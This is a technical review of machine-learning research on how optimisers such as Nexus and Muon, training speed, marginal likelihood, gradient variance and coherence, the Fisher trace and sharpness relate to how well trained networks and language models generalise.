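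Every GSM8K accuracy in the study is a whole percentage, while the scores on some other benchmarks have decimals. This suggests a sample of about 100 of the standard test's 1,319 questions, which would give each score a standard error of about 5 points. The two models in the main comparison probably do differ, because the Nexus model solved more than 95% of the problems that the AdamW model solved, plus many others, but another pair of runs could give a very different gap.

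The evidence that Nexus works for the intended reason is mixed. When Chen and colleagues increased the inner step from 0.01 to 0.10, the average gradient similarity between training text and the private text rose from 0.225 to 0.304, and average benchmark accuracy rose from 38.2% to 40.2%. At 0.40, similarity rose further, but the pre-training loss got worse and accuracy fell to 37.7%.

They also estimated the minimiser for each benchmark by training the finished models on that benchmark. The GSM8K minimiser was about 3% closer to the Nexus model than to the AdamW model. However, the gradient similarity between the training text and GSM8K was lower with Nexus (0.033 against 0.037), even though the largest gain was on GSM8K.

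Training with Nexus also led to flatter regions. At step 50,000 of the smaller model's training, the largest curvature in any direction was 1.6 with Nexus and 8.3 with AdamW. Chen and colleagues accept that they can't yet separate the effect of flatness from that of closer minimisers, so the results also fit Liu and colleagues' explanation. Either way, they are good evidence for the causal claim, because only the update rule changed.

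### How a small change in loss can accompany a large change in accuracy

Two models can differ by only 0.004 in pre-training loss and still differ by 15 points in accuracy. Pre-training loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a large improvement on a rare kind barely affects it. If 1% of tokens involve multi-step arithmetic, lowering the loss on those tokens by 0.3 lowers the average by only 0.003.

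Accuracy on maths problems also magnifies small improvements, because one wrong step usually ruins the answer. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right independently with probability q, it solves the problem with probability q¹⁰. Raising q from 0.921 to 0.949 increases the chance of solving the problem from 44% to 59%, while the loss on each step falls by only about 0.03.

That is close to the actual fall in GSM8K loss (0.032), but the match shouldn't be taken too seriously. The loss on a written solution includes every word, and most of those words could be different without affecting the answer. A model can therefore lower its loss by imitating the wording better without solving more problems, or solve more problems in its own words without lowering its loss. The table has examples of both. Under the cosine schedule, GSM8K loss fell by 0.043 while accuracy dropped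 a point, and on public data, the loss rose while accuracy gained three points.

The average over many benchmarks is therefore better evidence than accuracy on any one benchmark, but it still depends on the stage of training. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned from an earlier checkpoint, at which Nexus had a lower average benchmark loss than AdamW but was 1.5 points less accurate. After fine-tuning, Nexus was 2.0 points more accurate.

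### The case that data determines downstream loss

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, reached a conclusion that seems to leave little room for the optimiser. They collected more than 6,000 checkpoints of language models and plotted each one's loss on ordinary text against its loss on benchmark answers. This is a matched-loss plot for language models. Checkpoints trained with the same recipe lay close to a curve of the form

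L_y = A (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

where L_x and L_y are the two losses, E_x and E_y are the lowest values they can reach, and A and κ are fitted constants. Mayilvahanan and colleagues then changed one part of the recipe at a time to see whether the curve moved.

Changing the pre-training data substantially changed the relationship between loss on ordinary text and loss on benchmarks. Two models with the same architecture and 417 million weights each had an average loss of 3.58 on ordinary text, but the average benchmark loss was 4.04 for the one trained on educational web pages and 4.78 for the one trained on a general web collection. Replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, had a limited effect, and changing the model size or optimiser settings had almost none. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that two models trained on the same data to similar losses will have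 closely matched downstream losses.

Their test of optimisers was narrow. They varied the step size, its schedule and the weight decay, but their results cover only AdamW because they excluded the runs with plain Adam, which generally failed to converge. They say that a new kind of optimiser might move the curve.

Even in their own data, a transformer and a Mamba model with equal loss on the educational pages differed by 0.16 in average benchmark loss. Nexus changed the average benchmark loss by about 0.03, which would be hard to see on a plot where changing the data moves models by 0.7. The two studies are therefore compatible. Data has by far the larger effect on downstream loss, but developers choosing between two runs on the same data may still care about a difference of 0.03.

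The disagreement with Liu and colleagues over model size is harder to dismiss, since they found that larger models transfer better at equal loss. The results probably differ because Liu and colleagues' models had almost reached the lowest possible loss, so any further gain in transfer had to occur at nearly constant loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied models of real text, which were probably still far from that limit. For example, they trained their own models of about 420 million weights on at most about 8.4 billion tokens. The measures also differed, since Liu and colleagues scored classifiers built on the model's representations, while Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the model's loss on correct answers.

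### Muon and simplicity bias

Muon is the obvious candidate for an optimiser that shifts the curve, because it changes the update more than a new step size does. If a layer's gradient has two independent directions, one ten times the size of the other, SGD moves the weights ten times as far in the larger one. It therefore tends to learn the strongest pattern in the data first. This is one form of simplicity bias, a preference for simple solutions over complicated ones that fit equally well. Idealised Muon moves the weights equally far in both directions, which should weaken that preference and help the model learn rarer patterns.

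Earlier work that Chen and colleagues cite supports part of this reasoning. It found that Muon produces weight matrices of higher rank than Adam does, meaning they have more independent directions. Muon's solutions are therefore less simple by that measure.

Chen and colleagues found no sign that training with Muon instead of AdamW improves performance on downstream tasks at equal pre-training loss. Their 3-billion-weight model reached a pre-training loss of 1.577 with Muon and 1.606 with AdamW, and its average accuracy was 2.3 points higher with Muon. But when they plotted downstream loss against pre-training loss during training, the curves for the two optimisers almost coincided. Muon's advantage seems to come from reaching a lower pre-training loss, which ordinary training logs already record.

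The Muon run also gives a rough way to correct for the small difference in pre-training loss between AdamW and Nexus. Moving from AdamW to Muon lowered the pre-training loss by 0.029 and the average benchmark loss by 0.027. At that rate, Nexus's 0.004 lower pre-training loss would reduce the benchmark loss by about 0.004. Nexus actually reduced it by 0.032 in the main comparison and by 0.022 on average over the two runs, so a better fit to the pre-training text can't account for most of the reduction.

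Muon and AdamW may learn different functions even if their average loss curves overlap, as the volatility forecasts of Cortesi and colleagues illustrate. Muon's weaker simplicity bias could matter for rare facts or unusual inputs that the eight benchmarks hardly cover. It could also do harm if the weaker patterns Muon learns are accidental.

Nexus and Muon also do not yet work well together. When Nexus was added to Muon, pre-training loss fell more slowly, and the combination did worse on downstream tasks than AdamW with Nexus. Chen and colleagues have not identified the cause, but they suspect either numerical problems with the size of the inner step or an interaction with the procedure Muon uses to even out its updates.

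## Training speed as a score for comparing models

Muon lowered the pre-training loss faster than AdamW, and its advantage on downstream tasks seems to come from that alone. But training speed might also be informative when two runs end at the same training loss. If the run that reached that loss sooner usually predicts new data better, we could use the recorded training losses to choose between the two models.

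Lyle, Schut and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect this in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020). They showed that, for some simple models, a kind of sum of training losses is a lower bound on the marginal likelihood, a standard Bayesian score for comparing models.

### Predicting each example before learning from it

A Bayesian model consists of a prior, which is a probability distribution over the weights, and a rule that gives the probability of the data for any particular weights. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the whole training set D, averaged over the prior on the weights θ:

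P(D) = ∫ P(D | θ) P(θ) dθ

We can also calculate it one example at a time. It equals the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each example after learning from the earlier ones. In logarithms,

log P(D) = Σᵢ log P(Dᵢ | D₁, …, Dᵢ₋₁)

Suppose a model initially treats every possible bias of a coin as equally plausible, and the coin then lands heads three times. The model gives the first head a probability of 1/2, the second 2/3 and the third 3/4, so the marginal likelihood is 1/4. For a model that assumes a fair coin, it is 1/8.

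The negative logarithm of each probability is the model's loss on an example it has not yet learned from. These losses add up to −log P(D), which is the area under the model's learning curve. A model that learns a lot from the first few examples tends to have a small area and therefore a high marginal likelihood. The table below gives the losses of three models on five successive examples.

| Example | Model A | Model B | Model C |
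|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Probability of all five | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

All three models end with a loss of 0.1, so the final loss doesn't favor any of them. But the data are about 2.7 times as probable under A as under B (e^(2.5 − 1.5) ≈ 2.7), because A learned sooner. Model C learned fastest after the first example but has the worst score, because it gave the correct answer to that example a probability of only 0.05.

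A "model" here means an architecture together with a prior, not a set of trained weights. The marginal likelihood averages over all the weights the prior allows, so two sets of trained weights from the same model have the same marginal likelihood. The theory therefore provides a way to compare architectures or priors, but not to choose between two training runs of the same network.

### Estimating the score with gradient descent

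The exact probability of each example is an average over the posterior, which is the distribution over weights after the model has learned from the earlier examples. This average is usually too expensive to calculate for neural networks. Lyle and colleagues instead draw one set of weights θᵢ from each posterior and record its loss on the next example. On average, this gives a lower bound:

log P(D) ≥ Σᵢ E[log P(Dᵢ | θᵢ)]

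Suppose two equally plausible sets of weights give the next label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The average probability is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.69, but the average of the two losses is 1.20. The gap of 0.51 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new posteriors, which measures how much the posterior changes when the model is updated on the label. The bound is therefore loosest for models whose posteriors change a lot. Drawing several sets of weights and averaging their probabilities before taking the logarithm narrows the gap.

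For linear regression with more weights than examples and no noise in the labels, gradient descent can produce exact samples from the posterior. Each sample comes from drawing starting weights from the prior and training to convergence on the earlier examples. In the opening two-weight example, gradient descent moves the weights only in the direction (2, 1), until they reach the line 2w₁ + w₂ = 5. Their position along the line, which the data don't constrain, stays as random as it was in the prior. If the prior has the same spread in every direction, this matches the posterior, which excludes all weights off the line and keeps the prior's uncertainty along it.

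If the labels are noisy, the method adds random noise to them and includes a penalty that pulls the weights towards their starting values. A modified form of gradient descent also gives exact samples for infinitely wide networks, because these networks behave like linear models during training.

The sum of losses from this procedure differs from an ordinary training curve because each loss comes from an example the model has not yet trained on, and the model trains to convergence before moving to the next example.

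Lyle and colleagues tested the estimates on an artificial regression task with 30 features. The first fifteen features were noisy copies of the label, and the other fifteen were pure noise. Each candidate model used the first k features. The exact marginal likelihood and all the estimates were highest for the model with k = 15, which used only the informative features. On handwritten digits, an infinitely wide convolutional network had a higher estimate than a fully connected one.

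Unlike this procedure, ordinary SGD usually starts from a single random point, does not train to convergence between examples, and goes through the same examples many times. Lyle and colleagues therefore present the link between SGD's sum of training losses and performance on new data as a conjecture. They reason that fast learning suggests that updates from one batch also reduce the loss on others.

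### Why losses from the first pass are different

When SGD reaches batch k, the loss on that batch has two parts:

loss on batch k = its loss at the starting weights + Σ_{j<k} (change due to update j)

*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* shows that the loss on each batch in the first pass through the training set is an unbiased held-out score, because no earlier update has used that batch. The same is true for a language model that trains on its text once. On later passes, the network has already trained on each batch, so it can have a low loss just because it has memorised the batch.

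If each image has a random label from ten classes, the average loss during the first pass through the data can't fall below log 10, or about 2.3, because the earlier labels don't help to predict the later ones. On later passes the network can memorise the labels, and its loss can fall to zero. A sum dominated by these later passes could therefore look excellent, even though the first-pass losses would show that the network had learned nothing general.

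Experiments in the thesis suggest that the bias on later passes may be small. In several networks trained on CIFAR-10, single updates had similar effects on the loss for other training images and for validation images (held-out images for comparing models), even after several epochs. Both effects were much smaller than the effect on the batch that produced the update.

A bias too small to detect in one update can still accumulate. With batches of 128 images, an epoch on CIFAR-10 takes 391 updates, so a bias of 0.001 per update would produce a gap of about 0.4 between training and test loss in one epoch.

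After many epochs, it is hard to choose which training losses to sum. Losses from the first pass are unbiased estimates of the loss on new examples, but for weights that training has since changed. Recent losses are computed with nearly the final weights, but on examples the network has already seen.

Language models trained in a single pass avoid this dilemma, but adding their older losses to the recent ones mainly gives information about earlier versions of the model.

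### Tests with ordinary networks

Some measures of training speed had already done well in large comparisons of generalisation measures. Lyle and colleagues then tested their conjecture on Fashion-MNIST by training several fully connected and convolutional networks with SGD until convergence and averaging the results over ten runs. Architectures with a lower sum of training losses tended to have a lower test loss. They call the correlation strong but don't give a coefficient, and they compared only a few architectures.

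They also trained a linear layer to combine the networks' outputs, and it gave larger weights to the networks with lower test loss. Within a single network, they grouped the units of the last hidden layer by the size of their outgoing weights, and the groups with larger weights predicted the label better throughout training. This suggests that SGD may favour the parts of a network that learn quickly. Lyle and colleagues prove a version of this claim for linear combinations of Bayesian models, assuming the models' errors are independent.

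The largest tests come from Ru, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *Speedy Performance Estimation for Neural Architecture Search*. Architecture search is the automated comparison of many network designs, often hundreds or more. Training every design fully is expensive, so researchers want a score that predicts the final ranking after a few epochs. Ru and colleagues used

score after T epochs = Σₜ (average training loss during epoch t)

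where t runs from 1 to T and a lower score is better. They also tried a version that sums only the last E epochs, and one that multiplies each epoch's loss by γ^(T − t), which gives older epochs less weight.

They compared these scores with final test accuracy using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The designs included 6,466 from the NASBench-201 benchmark, 5,000 from the larger DARTS collection, 50,000 from two families of residual networks, and 552 randomly wired networks. Within each comparison, every design had the same training recipe.

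During the first half of training, the last-epoch and weighted scores ranked designs better than any of the alternatives, which included validation accuracy at the same epoch, the sum of validation losses, and a model that extrapolates learning curves. The extrapolation model needs about 100 fully trained designs to learn from. Ru and colleagues also tested three scores that need almost no training. One of these, SynFlow, had a rank correlation of 0.74 on NASBench-201 but less than 0.2 on DARTS.

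A search on NASBench-201 guided by the weighted score after 10 epochs found designs with lower test error than equally long searches guided by validation accuracy after 10 or 200 epochs.

Some searches save more time by training one large "supernetwork" that contains every design. Each design inherits its weights from the supernetwork. Ru and colleagues trained randomly chosen designs for another 100 batches, then ranked them by the sum of training losses over those batches and, separately, by their validation accuracy afterwards. The table compares these rankings with the accuracy the same designs reached when trained separately from scratch. For DARTS, a fitted model predicted that accuracy. The first three rows are for different ways of training the supernetwork, and all the results are for CIFAR-10.

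| Designs and supernetwork training | Rank correlation, training losses | Rank correlation, validation accuracy | Accuracy of top ten, training losses | Accuracy of top ten, validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASBench-201, RandNAS | 0.70 | 0.44 | 92.67% | 91.47% |
| NASBench-201, FairNAS | 0.84 | 0.56 | 92.70% | 91.73% |
| NASBench-201, MultiPaths | 0.83 | 0.67 | 92.63% | 91.77% |
| DARTS, RandNAS | 0.30 | 0.11 | 93.64% | 93.20% |

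The training losses gave a better ranking in every case. Ru and colleagues describe the improvement in rank correlation as 170% to 300%, but on NASBench-201 it was only 24% to 71% across 100, 200 and 300 extra batches. The designs selected using the training losses were 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate after 100 batches.

### How much of the training record the score uses

Surprisingly, training losses can predict test accuracy better than validation results do. Ru and colleagues think this is because training losses measure how well updates from one batch carry over to later batches. They point out that the loss on a single batch predicts final accuracy less well than the sum of losses does. But single-batch losses are also noisier, so averaging them over a whole epoch would improve the prediction even if training speed didn't matter.

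The choice of E makes the role of speed less clear. Among the versions that sum only the last E epochs, E = 1 consistently worked best. That score is just the average training loss during the latest epoch, which most training logs already contain, and it ignores how the network reached that loss.

The weighted version also uses the losses from earlier epochs. With the recommended γ of 0.999, the first of 100 epochs has about 91% of the weight of the last, so the score is close to a plain sum. It did better than the last-epoch score when training had been short, which suggests that the earlier losses contain some extra information. But the designs also differed in their current training losses, and a design with a lower training loss may simply be better able to fit the data, so these experiments don't show that the path to a given loss matters.

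The scores also become less useful when a tie-breaker is most needed, because once designs start to overfit, their recent training losses are close to zero and hard to tell apart. Near the end of training, validation accuracy is the better predictor, and Ru and colleagues say their score isn't meant to replace it. They suggest fully training about ten designs, finding the earliest epoch at which any of them overfits, and calculating the score 90% of the way to that epoch.

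### When fast learners score badly

In *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) dispute the connection between marginal likelihood, training speed and performance on new data. They argue that the marginal likelihood measures how probable the training data were under the prior, whereas someone choosing a trained model wants to know how well it will predict new data.

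Model C in the first table illustrates the problem. Its total loss is 1.9 higher than A's because of its loss of 3.0 on the first example, though it predicts as well as A or better from the second example onwards. Even if C's loss then settled at 0.09 while A's stayed at 0.1, C would need another 190 examples to bring its total level with A's.

Vague priors can produce this pattern. Suppose a model is learning the mean of some measurements that lie near zero and have a standard deviation of 1. Widening the standard deviation of its prior on the mean from 10 to 1,000 makes the data about 100 times less probable, but after a few measurements the two priors give almost identical predictions. Lotfi and colleagues give a similar example in which one model learns faster and fits better than another but has a lower marginal likelihood.

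They also generated 100 noisy points from a sum of waves with nine frequencies and compared a model that could represent all nine with one that could represent only the lowest three. After about 50 points, the nine-frequency model predicted new points better, but its log marginal likelihood on the full dataset was 28.9, compared with 53.8 for the three-frequency model. The order would have reversed only after about 297 points. The nine-frequency model's prior allowed the high-frequency waves to be as large as the low-frequency ones, which made its early predictions poor and lowered its marginal likelihood. With a prior that favored smaller high-frequency waves, the model had a much higher marginal likelihood, and its fit after 50 points was almost identical to the fit with the original prior.

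Lotfi and colleagues propose leaving out the early terms. Their conditional marginal likelihood starts the sum at example m:

Σᵢ₌ₘⁿ log P(Dᵢ | D₁, …, Dᵢ₋₁)

If the sum starts from the second example, the losses total 0.8 for A, 1.8 for B and 0.4 for C, so C now comes first. For the waves, leaving out the early terms also reversed the ranking in favour of the nine-frequency model. But this remedy is close to ordinary held-out testing, because it fits the model to the first m − 1 examples and scores it on the rest.

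Dropping early terms from the Bayesian sum leaves only held-out scores, because every term comes from an example the model has not yet learned from. Dropping the early epochs from a sum of SGD training losses has a different effect. When SGD makes many passes over the data, the early epochs include the only losses on unseen examples, so dropping them leaves only losses on examples the network has already seen.

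### Does the objection apply to neural networks?

Lotfi and colleagues also compared six architectures on increasingly large parts of CIFAR-10. DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet learned faster from few examples than ResNet-18 and VGG19 but ranked lower when there was more data. The marginal likelihood correlated positively with performance on new images for small training sets and negatively for larger ones. The conditional marginal likelihood correlated positively throughout.

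In a second experiment, they estimated the marginal likelihood of 25 convolutional and residual networks. Its correlation with test accuracy was positive when the prior kept the weights close to zero, but became increasingly negative as they loosened the prior. The prior had little effect on test accuracy. Adjusting the prior separately for each layer made the correlation positive again.

These estimates used the Laplace approximation, which describes the posterior by the curvature around one solution. It penalises networks for having many weights and leaves out other solutions that fit equally well. The second experiment is therefore evidence against this estimate of the marginal likelihood, but not direct evidence against the sum of training losses that Ru and colleagues used.

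A bad first prediction is also less likely to distort a sum from ordinary training. A classifier with standard starting weights usually gives the classes similar probabilities, so with ten classes most networks begin with a loss near 2.3. The sum includes hundreds or thousands of batches, so a poor start on a few of them changes the total little. But the results for DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet are harder to dismiss, because they suggest that the architecture that learns most from a little data isn't always the best choice when there is a lot.

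Part of the disagreement is about what speed means. Lyle and colleagues first describe it as the number of examples a model needs before it predicts accurately. By that definition, C is the fastest of the three models, since it reaches a loss of 0.1 after one example while A needs three. The later thesis defines speed as the area under the learning curve, which in effect averages over every possible threshold. C reaches the thresholds between 0.1 and 0.4 no later than A does, but A starts below every threshold between 0.7 and 3.0. Under the thesis's definition, speed and marginal likelihood are the same quantity, but this doesn't establish that the quantity predicts performance on new data.

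Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, defend the marginal likelihood on other grounds. They point out that a high value guarantees good performance on new data, provided the posterior is accurate. For losses between 0 and b, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples:

average loss on new data ≤ b / (1 − e^−b) × [1 − (δ P(D))^(1/n)]

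The left-hand side is an average over weights drawn from the posterior. With b = 4, δ = 0.05 and the five losses in the first table, the limits are 2.42 for A, 2.72 for B and 2.94 for C. All three are far above the models' most recent loss of 0.1, so the guarantee doesn't mean that A will do better than C. Lotfi and colleagues argue more generally that a link between marginal likelihood and an upper limit on error doesn't justify ranking models by marginal likelihood. Arbel and colleagues consider the debate far from settled.

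### Comparing two runs of one architecture

Most of this evidence comes from comparing architectures, but when two models fit the data equally well, they are often two solutions of the same network. In that case, training speed can depend heavily on settings that don't affect the quality of the solution.

In the opening two-weight example, gradient descent from (0, 0) reaches the same solution with a step size of 0.1 or 0.05, but the training losses, including the loss at the starting point, add up to about 16.7 for 0.1 and 28.6 for 0.05. The sign-descent run has the same losses as the 0.1 run, and therefore the same sum, but reaches a different solution.

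Ru and colleagues avoided the first problem by using the same training recipe for every design in a comparison. They note that settings such as the step size affect the training curve, and leave comparisons between different settings for future work. They therefore didn't test whether their score can choose between, say, an SGD run and an Adam run.

Training speed may also fail to separate models trained with the same recipe from different random starting weights. Mao and colleagues found that such runs follow very similar paths, which would leave little difference in speed. When the starting weights do matter, their effect may not show up in the speed, as with the networks that had first memorised random labels.

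A more direct test would train many runs of one architecture on the same data, group them by final training loss, and check whether the first-pass losses predict test loss within each group. If the runs used different step sizes, the analysis would also have to separate the effect of speed from that of step size. The first-pass losses would be useful in practice only if they predicted test loss better than a small held-out set does, since scoring a trained model on a few hundred new examples takes very little compute.

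## Gradient and curvature measurements taken during training

Sharpness, gradient variance and the Fisher trace use information about gradients and weights that a sum of training losses leaves out. Gradient variance is how much the gradients differ between training examples. The Fisher trace is the average squared gradient norm when the labels are drawn from the model's own predictions. All three measurements have had some success in networks trained on a single task, but none of them explained which runs did better in a later test on networks trained on several tasks at once.

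### Gradient variance

Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on training example i, and g the average of these gradients over all N examples. The gradient variance is

Γ = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖gᵢ − g‖²

It is low when the examples call for similar changes to the weights, or when all the gradients are small.

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, gave a reason to expect SGD to favour low values. They proved the link between SGD and the penalty that Geiping and colleagues later added to full-batch training. Averaged over random divisions of the data into batches of B examples, the penalised loss is

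training loss + (ε/4) ‖g‖² + (ε/4B) × (N − B)/(N − 1) × Γ

where ε is the step size. With 50,000 training examples and a fixed step size, cutting the batch from 5,000 to 128 makes the weight on Γ about 43 times larger. This could explain why small batches often lead to better results on new data.

The penalty arises because each step changes the gradients that follow, which is the effect Nexus relies on. For two batches whose gradients at the starting weights are g₁ and g₂, this effect adds (ε²/2) ∇(g₁ · g₂) to the average change in the weights. A smooth descent of the same length on the ordinary loss would add both this term and a second one, (ε²/4) ∇(‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²). SGD lacks the second term, so it ends up at weights where the batch gradients are smaller.

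Smith and colleagues tested the theory by training a residual network on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs. With the ordinary loss, the step size that gave the best test accuracy was 16 times the one that gave the best training accuracy. When they added the penalty to the loss, the same step size was best for both. Larger steps therefore seem to improve predictions on new data mainly by strengthening the penalty.

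Another experiment replaced each update with 16 smaller updates on the same batch, which keeps the randomness of small batches but weakens the penalty. The best test accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.8%, which suggests that the benefit comes from the step size and not from the randomness alone.

The proof assumes that the step size multiplied by the number of batches per epoch is small. Smith and colleagues call this an extreme approximation, and the product was about 24 at their best step size. Their experiments show that strengthening the penalty can improve a network, but they don't show that finished networks can be ranked by their gradient variance.

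Ranking runs by gradient variance would need care, because every gradient shrinks to zero as a network approaches a perfect fit. The variance therefore approaches zero whether the solution is good or bad, and is informative only when comparing runs at the same nonzero training loss.

Calculating Γ directly requires a separate gradient for every example. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews used a cheaper method in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, which compares the average squared gradient norm for small batches, G_B, with that for large batches, G_L. If the batches contain B and L examples, and both are much smaller than the training set,

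Γ ≈ (G_B − G_L) / (1/B − 1/L)

For example, if the average squared gradient norm is 5 for batches of 16 and 1.4 for batches of 160, the per-example gradient variance is about 64.

### Gradient coherence

In *Coherent Gradients*, Chatterjee (2020) proposed that networks generalise when the gradients of different examples reinforce one another. The average gradient is then strongest in directions that reduce the loss on many examples, so training changes the weights mostly in those directions.

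Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, measure this with

α = ‖g‖² / (average of ‖gᵢ‖²)

A small step along the average gradient g lowers the average loss by an amount proportional to ‖g‖². If each example could have its own step, along its own gradient gᵢ, the average reduction would be proportional to the average of ‖gᵢ‖². α is the ratio of the first reduction to the second. It is 1 when all the gradients are identical and 1/m when m examples have gradients at right angles to one another. Multiplying α by m gives the number of examples, including itself, that a step along a typical example's gradient helps.

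Their illustration uses a linear model with six weights and four training examples. In the "real" dataset, each example has one feature of its own and one that all the examples share. In the "random" dataset, the shared feature is missing. The label is 1 or −1, and every feature present equals the label.

Gradient descent from zero fits the real dataset with a weight of 0.8 on the shared feature and 0.2 on each private one. On a fifth example with a new private feature, it predicts 0.8 times the correct label. A memorising solution, with a weight of 1 on each private feature and 0 on the shared one, fits the same four examples but predicts 0 on the fifth. Each example helps 2.5 examples in the real dataset (α = 5/8) and only itself in the random one (α = 1/4).

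Researchers often treat gradient variance as the inverse of coherence, but the exact relationship is

Γ = (1 − α) × (average of ‖gᵢ‖²)

In the illustration, when the model's error on each training example is r, the gradient variance is 0.75r² for both datasets. The shared feature makes the gradients longer but doesn't increase their variance. At the same training loss, α therefore distinguishes the dataset that allows generalisation from the one that doesn't, and gradient variance can't.

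In larger experiments, Chatterjee and Zielinski trained one ResNet-50 on ImageNet and another on a version in which random noise replaced the images. Both networks could memorise their training data, but only the first predicted new data well. Across several common image networks, α took very different values on real and random data. They also report that suppressing gradient directions supported by few examples can greatly reduce overfitting. This is better evidence that coherence matters than the comparison of real and random data alone.

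Comparing real data with noise is much easier than comparing two networks that fit the same real data. Coherence also changes during training for reasons unrelated to the final result. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) notes that once a network has fitted most examples, the remaining difficult ones strongly influence the average gradient. It also quotes an earlier analysis that called the connection between coherence and generalisation "complicated".

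### The Fisher trace early in training

The Fisher trace replaces the true label of each training input x with a label ŷ drawn at random from the model's own predicted probabilities:

Fisher trace = average over x and ŷ of ‖∇ loss(x, ŷ)‖²

Suppose a classifier with one weight w gives label 1 a probability of p = 1 / (1 + e^(−wx)), and a label is drawn from that prediction. The gradient is (p − 1)x if the label is 1 and px if it is 0, so the average squared gradient, which is the Fisher trace for this input, is p(1 − p)x². At x = 1, this is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The calculation needs training inputs but not their true labels. The Fisher trace equals the trace of the Hessian when the model's predicted probabilities are correct, so it is also an approximate measure of curvature.

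In *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020) found that the Fisher trace can rise sharply in the first few epochs when the step size is too small. They compared runs at a training loss chosen to be near the peak, which the runs reached after two to seven epochs. On ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, runs with a lower early Fisher trace tended to have higher final test accuracy.

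This correlation comes mainly from three step sizes on each dataset, with similar results for different batch sizes. A larger step size could lower the Fisher trace and improve the final network for separate reasons. To test this, Jastrzębski and colleagues used a step size 10 to 30 times smaller than the best one and added a penalty that lowers the Fisher trace. On CIFAR-10, a simple convolutional network reached 76.9% test accuracy with the best step size, 71.3% with the small one, and 79.7% with the small one and the penalty. The small step size without the penalty still gave about 100% training accuracy, so the problem wasn't visible in training accuracy.

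The penalty also improved results in four of five settings that used the best step size and data augmentation. Test accuracy rose from 59.8% to 65.1% for VGG-11 on CIFAR-100, but fell from 74.4% to 74.2% for DenseNet.

The penalty no longer closed the gap from using a small step size when the researchers introduced it later in training. They also trained two networks for 20 epochs, one with strong regularisation and one with weak, then continued each in eight separate runs with the weak setting. All 16 runs finished under the same conditions, but those that started with a lower Fisher trace tended to reach flatter solutions, so early training can affect which solution a network reaches.

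One explanation is that a low Fisher trace discourages memorising. Early in training, the model's predictions are nearly random, so labels drawn from them resemble wrong labels. Penalising the gradients for such labels should slow the learning of mislabelled examples. When Jastrzębski and colleagues gave half of CIFAR-100's training images random labels, this penalty raised VGG-11's test accuracy from 30.1% to 51.3%. Penalising gradients for uniformly random labels worked almost as well, which fits this explanation.

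This is stronger evidence than most correlations with generalisation, because the researchers changed the quantity and test accuracy changed with it. But the penalty may also affect other properties of the network, and all the experiments used images.

### Sharpness

Rescaling a network's layers can change the sharpness measure of Keskar and colleagues even when the function stays the same. Adaptive sharpness avoids this by making the allowed change proportional to the weight:

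sharpness = average over batches of [largest L(w + δ) − L(w)]

where L is the loss on the batch and each entry of δ is at most ρ times the size of the corresponding weight.

Suppose a model multiplies its input by uv, the input and label are both 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function and have zero loss. If each weight can move by 0.01, the loss can rise to about 0.0002 from (1, 1) and 0.0051 from (10, 0.1), which makes the second pair look 25 times sharper. If each weight can instead move by 1% of its size, the loss can rise to about 0.0002 from either pair.

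Finding the change to millions of weights that raises the loss most requires a search. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) does this by repeatedly adjusting the weights to increase the loss within the allowed region, usually for about 20 steps.

Within each of several large collections of networks, they used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the ranking by sharpness with the ranking by test error. This correlation is the proportion of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the proportion they put in opposite orders. If flatter networks generalise better, as the argument about a shifting loss surface suggests, the correlation should be clearly positive.

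The correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative across 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, whose test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. Some of these networks may have been too far from a minimum for a fair test, so Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with a training error of 1% or less. Sharpness correlated strongly with test error among ResNets that used the same data augmentation, but the correlation across all the ResNets was weak and inconsistent in sign (0.30 and −0.36). The transformers showed no strong positive correlation, even among those that used the same augmentation.

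Sharpness followed the step size more reliably, with larger steps giving flatter solutions, especially among networks trained with the same augmentation. Sharpness therefore looks useful when large steps also help generalisation, as they often do for ResNets trained from scratch. But in 72 image classifiers based on CLIP, a network pre-trained on images and captions, large steps damaged the pre-trained features. The flatter classifiers consistently did worse on unusual kinds of image, such as sketches.

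Another collection is closer to the problem of choosing between tied runs. It contains 50 language classifiers fine-tuned from BERT that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy was similar on ordinary test sentences but differed greatly on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. In the larger group of 100 from which they came, accuracy on one subset of those sentences ranged from 5% to 55%. The correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04, so sharpness could not identify the better classifiers.

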